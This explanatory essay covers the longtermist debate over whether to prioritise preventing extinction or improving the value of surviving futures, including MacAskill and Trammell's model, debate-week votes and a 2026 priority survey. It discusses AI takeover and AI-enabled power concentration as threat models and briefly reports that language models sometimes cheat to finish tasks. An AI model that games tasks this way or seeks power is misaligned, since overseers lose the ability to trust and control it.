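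Research on flourishing may also have too little time to mature before AGI arrives. AI safety took many years to grow into a field that could absorb money and talented people, and research on flourishing may take as long. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell said that such work looks comparatively better if AGI is at least three years away. More than a year has passed since then, so this objection is now stronger.

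MacAskill and Trammell argue, however, that tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. If another problem is ten times less tractable, doubling its resources solves only 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. If a problem is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves it completely. They conclude that most problems that seem tractable at all differ in tractability by no more than a factor of about 100.

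This is reasonable for problems where people can see some way to make progress. It is less reassuring about the far future, where sceptics doubt that anyone can see one. The arithmetic shows how hopeless a very intractable problem would be, but it does not show that such problems are rare.

The history of AI safety is better evidence. About ten years ago, people who wanted to work on AI takeover or donate to that work had almost no options besides two small research organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MacAskill and Trammell doubted that the work was tractable. Researchers then identified more promising approaches, founders set up new organisations, and machine learning advanced enough for people to test ideas on real systems. Dozens of organisations now work on the problem. MacAskill and Trammell hope that the same will happen with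 flourishing. But a field can grow without making progress on its problem, and people chose AI safety as an example partly because it did grow, while most speculative fields that failed have been forgotten.

They also suggest starting with smaller versions of the later problems. For instance, governments will soon have to decide who can mine asteroids, and their decision may set a precedent for other star systems. Developers already choose what values to give AI systems. If a later system escaped human control, it might still create a better future with good values than without them. This work can begin before superintelligence, and it can train people to handle the larger decisions later.

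Many who voted for preventing extinction during the debate week agreed that flourishing matters more in principle. One thought that increasing the value of good futures was probably more important but "much less tractable". Tremlett was unconvinced that longtermists could do much beyond reducing extinction risk, and was uneasy about trying, because visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably seem bad today. Another voter doubted instead that preventing extinction was tractable, because a project is worth funding only if it lowers the risk over the long term, and few seem likely to do that.

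Forethought's combined estimates favour flourishing by much more than the conclusion suggests. If poor futures are 100 times as large a problem as not surviving, and the differences in neglectedness and tractability cancel out, an extra dollar for flourishing should do about 100 times as much good as one for survival. Using the ends of the ranges for neglectedness and tractability, the advantage is between 10 and 1,000 times. Yet MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that flourishing is at least in the same ballpark as survival. In the introduction to the series, MacAskill explains that doubts about tractability keep him from being confident that flourishing is the higher priority. That caution seems wise, but it implies that flourishing might be more than 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. For the two kinds of work to be equally good, it would have to be between 1,000 and 10,000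 times less tractable.

### What kind of world needs saving?

The model treats $S$ and $F$ as separate numbers, but the same things may affect both. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways, and its future may be poor even if somebody saves it. Trammell made this argument in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018).

Suppose the world is either well run or badly run, with equal probability. In a well-run world, $F$ is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, $F$ is 1% and the risk is 38%. Before we know which world we are in, the expected value of $F$ is 10% and the risk is 20%. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if our project hadn't prevented it. The probability that we are in the badly run world rises to

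$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.38}{0.5 \times 0.38 + 0.5 \times 0.02} = 95\%$$

The expected value of $F$ falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Raising $S$ by one percentage point is therefore worth only about a fifth of what we would have assumed, because the future it helps save is worth less. With the original numbers, an extra point of $F$ would go from being 8 times as valuable as an extra point of $S$ to about 42 times as valuable.

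This result assumes that the project removes the same share of the risk in both worlds, so nearly all the catastrophes it prevents are in the badly run one. If a project instead lowered the risk by one percentage point in each world, half of the catastrophes it prevented would be in the well-run world, and the expected value of the future it saved would still be 10%. Some projects may even work mainly in well-run worlds. For example, a pandemic warning system is useful only if governments act on its warnings.

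The correlation could also go the other way for AI. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computation could achieve with the best possible algorithms. If it could achieve a great deal, AI could become dangerous very quickly, which makes takeover more likely. But each computer could also produce more of whatever is valuable, so a future saved from takeover might be unusually good. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, though they accept that this is debatable.

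### When survival is unlikely

Future-shaping work looks much worse to people who think that civilisation will probably not survive. If $S$ is 1% and $F$ is 10%, an extra point of $S$ is worth ten times as much as an extra point of $F$, because raising $S$ to 2% doubles the expected value while raising $F$ to 11% increases it by only a tenth. Future-shaping work could still be better if it multiplied $F$ by a large enough number, but $F$ can increase at most tenfold from 10%.

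Such improvements would also be hard to plan. Someone who expects humanity to survive can assume that the future will develop from roughly the present world. But if survival is unlikely, it probably depends on something surprising, such as a war destroying the data centres, a small group using AI to seize power, or civilisation collapsing before anyone builds a dangerous system. A law about the rights of AI systems might not remain in force after any of these events.

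The same project could improve the future or make it worse, depending on why humanity survives. For example, a project to give governments more power over AI companies may help if humanity survives because governments take early warnings seriously and act sensibly. It may do harm if humanity survives only because governments blunder into a nuclear war that stops AI development. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the effects are the same size, the project has no expected benefit.

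If humanity survives for a surprising reason, that reason might even change what people should believe about ethics. For example, someone might think humanity's best hope is that human-level AI turns out to be impossible. That discovery could suggest that human minds are more special than they seemed, which might be evidence that animals matter less. Someone planning for worlds where humanity survives would then have to plan for values they don't hold now.

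These problems are less serious if survival depends on a single piece of luck. For example, an AI system might turn out to be safe only because of the random numbers its developers used to start training. The surviving world would otherwise be as people had expected, and their plans for it could still work. But most people who expect disaster don't describe survival this way.

### Projects that affect both

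Many projects change both $S$ and $F$, sometimes in opposite directions. The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk*, for example, multiplies $S$ by 1/0.99 by eliminating a 1% risk of extinction, but its authoritarian control multiplies $F$ by 0.95. The expected value of the future changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.99} \times 0.95 \approx 0.96$$

so the government makes the future about 4% worse. This doesn't depend on the starting values of $S$ and $F$, because both changes are proportional.

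The government would break even if the risk of extinction from bioterrorism were 5%. At 10%, it would make the future about 6% better. If the authoritarian control had only a 10% chance of lasting, the expected loss from it would be 0.5% of the future's value, which is less than the 1% gained from preventing extinction. People who agree about how bad authoritarianism is could therefore still disagree about this government if they differ on the risk of extinction or on whether later generations could get rid of the government. Someone who thinks the government might become much worse should also include that possibility in the expected loss.

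Other projects improve both the chance of survival and the value of the surviving future. Hutchinson's example is a pause in AI development, which would give the world more time to prepare for takeover, concentration of power and whatever else advanced AI might bring. Protecting employees who report problems at leading AI companies would help people discover many of these dangers early. A project that made survival 1% more likely and the surviving future 1% better would be worth roughly twice as much as one that did only one of these.

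Preventing dictatorship may also make survival more likely. One commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power might give it more and more control, which would make an AI takeover easier. If so, work to prevent AI-enabled coups would raise $S$ as well as $F$. But preventing dictatorship could also make survival less likely, because a dictator might be better at suppressing dangerous technology than a group of competing democracies, as the example of the world government suggests.

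Designing AI values could also help in both ways, since a system with good values is less likely to take over and might do less damage to the future if it did. In Tremlett's thread, the economist Zach Groff thought that much work on AI risk serves both aims. He added that designing democratic institutions for an age of AI might be tractable enough to compete with extinction prevention. Peter Wildeford, another voter, made a similar point about policy on global catastrophes, which usually deals with many kinds of disaster because killing every human is very hard.

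The debate has some practical use, although some people concluded otherwise because so few projects belong clearly on one side. Ultraviolet lamps protect people from pandemics without doing much to improve anyone's values, and research on the ownership of galaxies is about shaping the future, with little effect on pandemics. AI work is harder to classify, but funders still have to choose between preventing misaligned AI from seizing power and preventing people from seizing power with AI that obeys them. Solving alignment alone could make the second problem worse by giving a would-be dictator more reliable tools.

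MacAskill and Trammell recommend a portfolio that includes plenty of both kinds of work, because the combination that maximises a product of two numbers is unlikely to maximise either number alone. They think personal fit will often decide which kind of work someone should choose as a career. Research on flourishing suits generalists who are comfortable in a field without established methods, while many others would do more good in the better-developed field of reducing existential risk. They also suggest that some people save money or build skills now and use them once there are more opportunities.

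### What people decided

During the debate week in March 2025, around 80 people explained their views in the discussion thread with their votes shown beside their comments. Roughly twice as many of them disagreed as agreed with the statement that extra effort should go to preventing extinction. Commenters may not be typical of all voters. The definition of extinction also affected the result, because it excluded most AI takeovers.

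Cotton-Barratt's vote shows that the totals can be misleading. He disagreed strongly with the statement, though he thinks existential risk from AI deserves the most attention. In Tremlett's thread he explained that this risk is almost entirely about the value of the future, even if all humans die, and that the danger of literal extinction comes mostly from future wars. Someone with the same priorities but a more ordinary definition of extinction could have voted the other way.

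Many of those who disagreed doubted that the future would be good. Several mentioned factory farming or the possibility that people would treat digital minds as they treat livestock. Those who agreed often said that extinction prevention was more tractable, that people with different moral views could all support it, or that survival was necessary for anything else. The last reason is true but not enough, because in the model, if $F$ is 10%, people can guarantee survival and still lose 90% of what was possible.

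A smaller survey suggests that some specialists now rank the concentration of power above AI takeover. MacAskill ran it in February 2026 at the Existential Security Summit and described the results in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He asked people to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas by priority. Their combined ranking was:

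| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned, power-seeking AI |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risk |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate) |
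| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative even of those at the summit. The ranking also doesn't clearly favour future-shaping work. Biological risk, the clearest case of extinction prevention on the list, came fifth, but space governance, a very clear case of shaping the future, came last. The respondents seem to have favoured problems that could become urgent while AI is advancing fastest, whether work on them would prevent extinction or shape the future.

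Hutchinson also noticed longtermists moving away from work on preventing extinction, and asked people why. One explanation was that alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, when it seemed possible that AI systems wouldn't understand human goals at all. Large language models can work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, it is often for a reason that's easy to understand, as when they cheat to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so one more researcher may add less.

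AI has also advanced at a speed that could favour people who want power. If it had become superintelligent within days, nobody would have had time to plan how to control it, and if it had taken many decades, governments could have adapted. At the actual pace, a few people may have time to see how useful controlling superintelligence would be, while governments are too slow to stop them. Hutchinson's third explanation was that the US government had become unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

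These are all reasons to expect a larger gain from preventing the concentration of power, but they don't show that the gain would last. A well-aligned AI makes takeover less likely, which raises $S$. If $S$ rose from 80% to 90% and $F$ stayed at 10%, the ratio for cutting 1% of the shortfall would rise from 36 to 81, but the ratio for one extra percentage point would rise only from 8 to 9. Neither ratio would matter much to someone who expects the effects of political work to fade over time.

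Hutchinson suspected that some of the change had social causes, which can spread an idea whether or not it is correct. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the ambitions of AI companies more vivid, and growing political division in the United States made democracy seem more fragile. Longtermists also work with more people who don't share their interest in the very distant future and who find the concentration of power a more believable danger than extinction.

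A commenter, Tobias Häberli, disagreed about the history. He thought that longtermists had talked more about positive visions of the future a decade earlier and had become unusually focused on extinction only in the previous few years, so the recent change might be partly a return to older views. MacAskill saw the change as a correction to a lopsided allocation of money and people. On that view, longtermists could move some effort towards the concentration of power without deciding that it is the larger problem.

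Hutchinson decided to give somewhat more priority than before to dangers that wouldn't cause extinction. But she remained unsure that they were as important as extinction, and worried that she was following the people around her without fully understanding their reasons.
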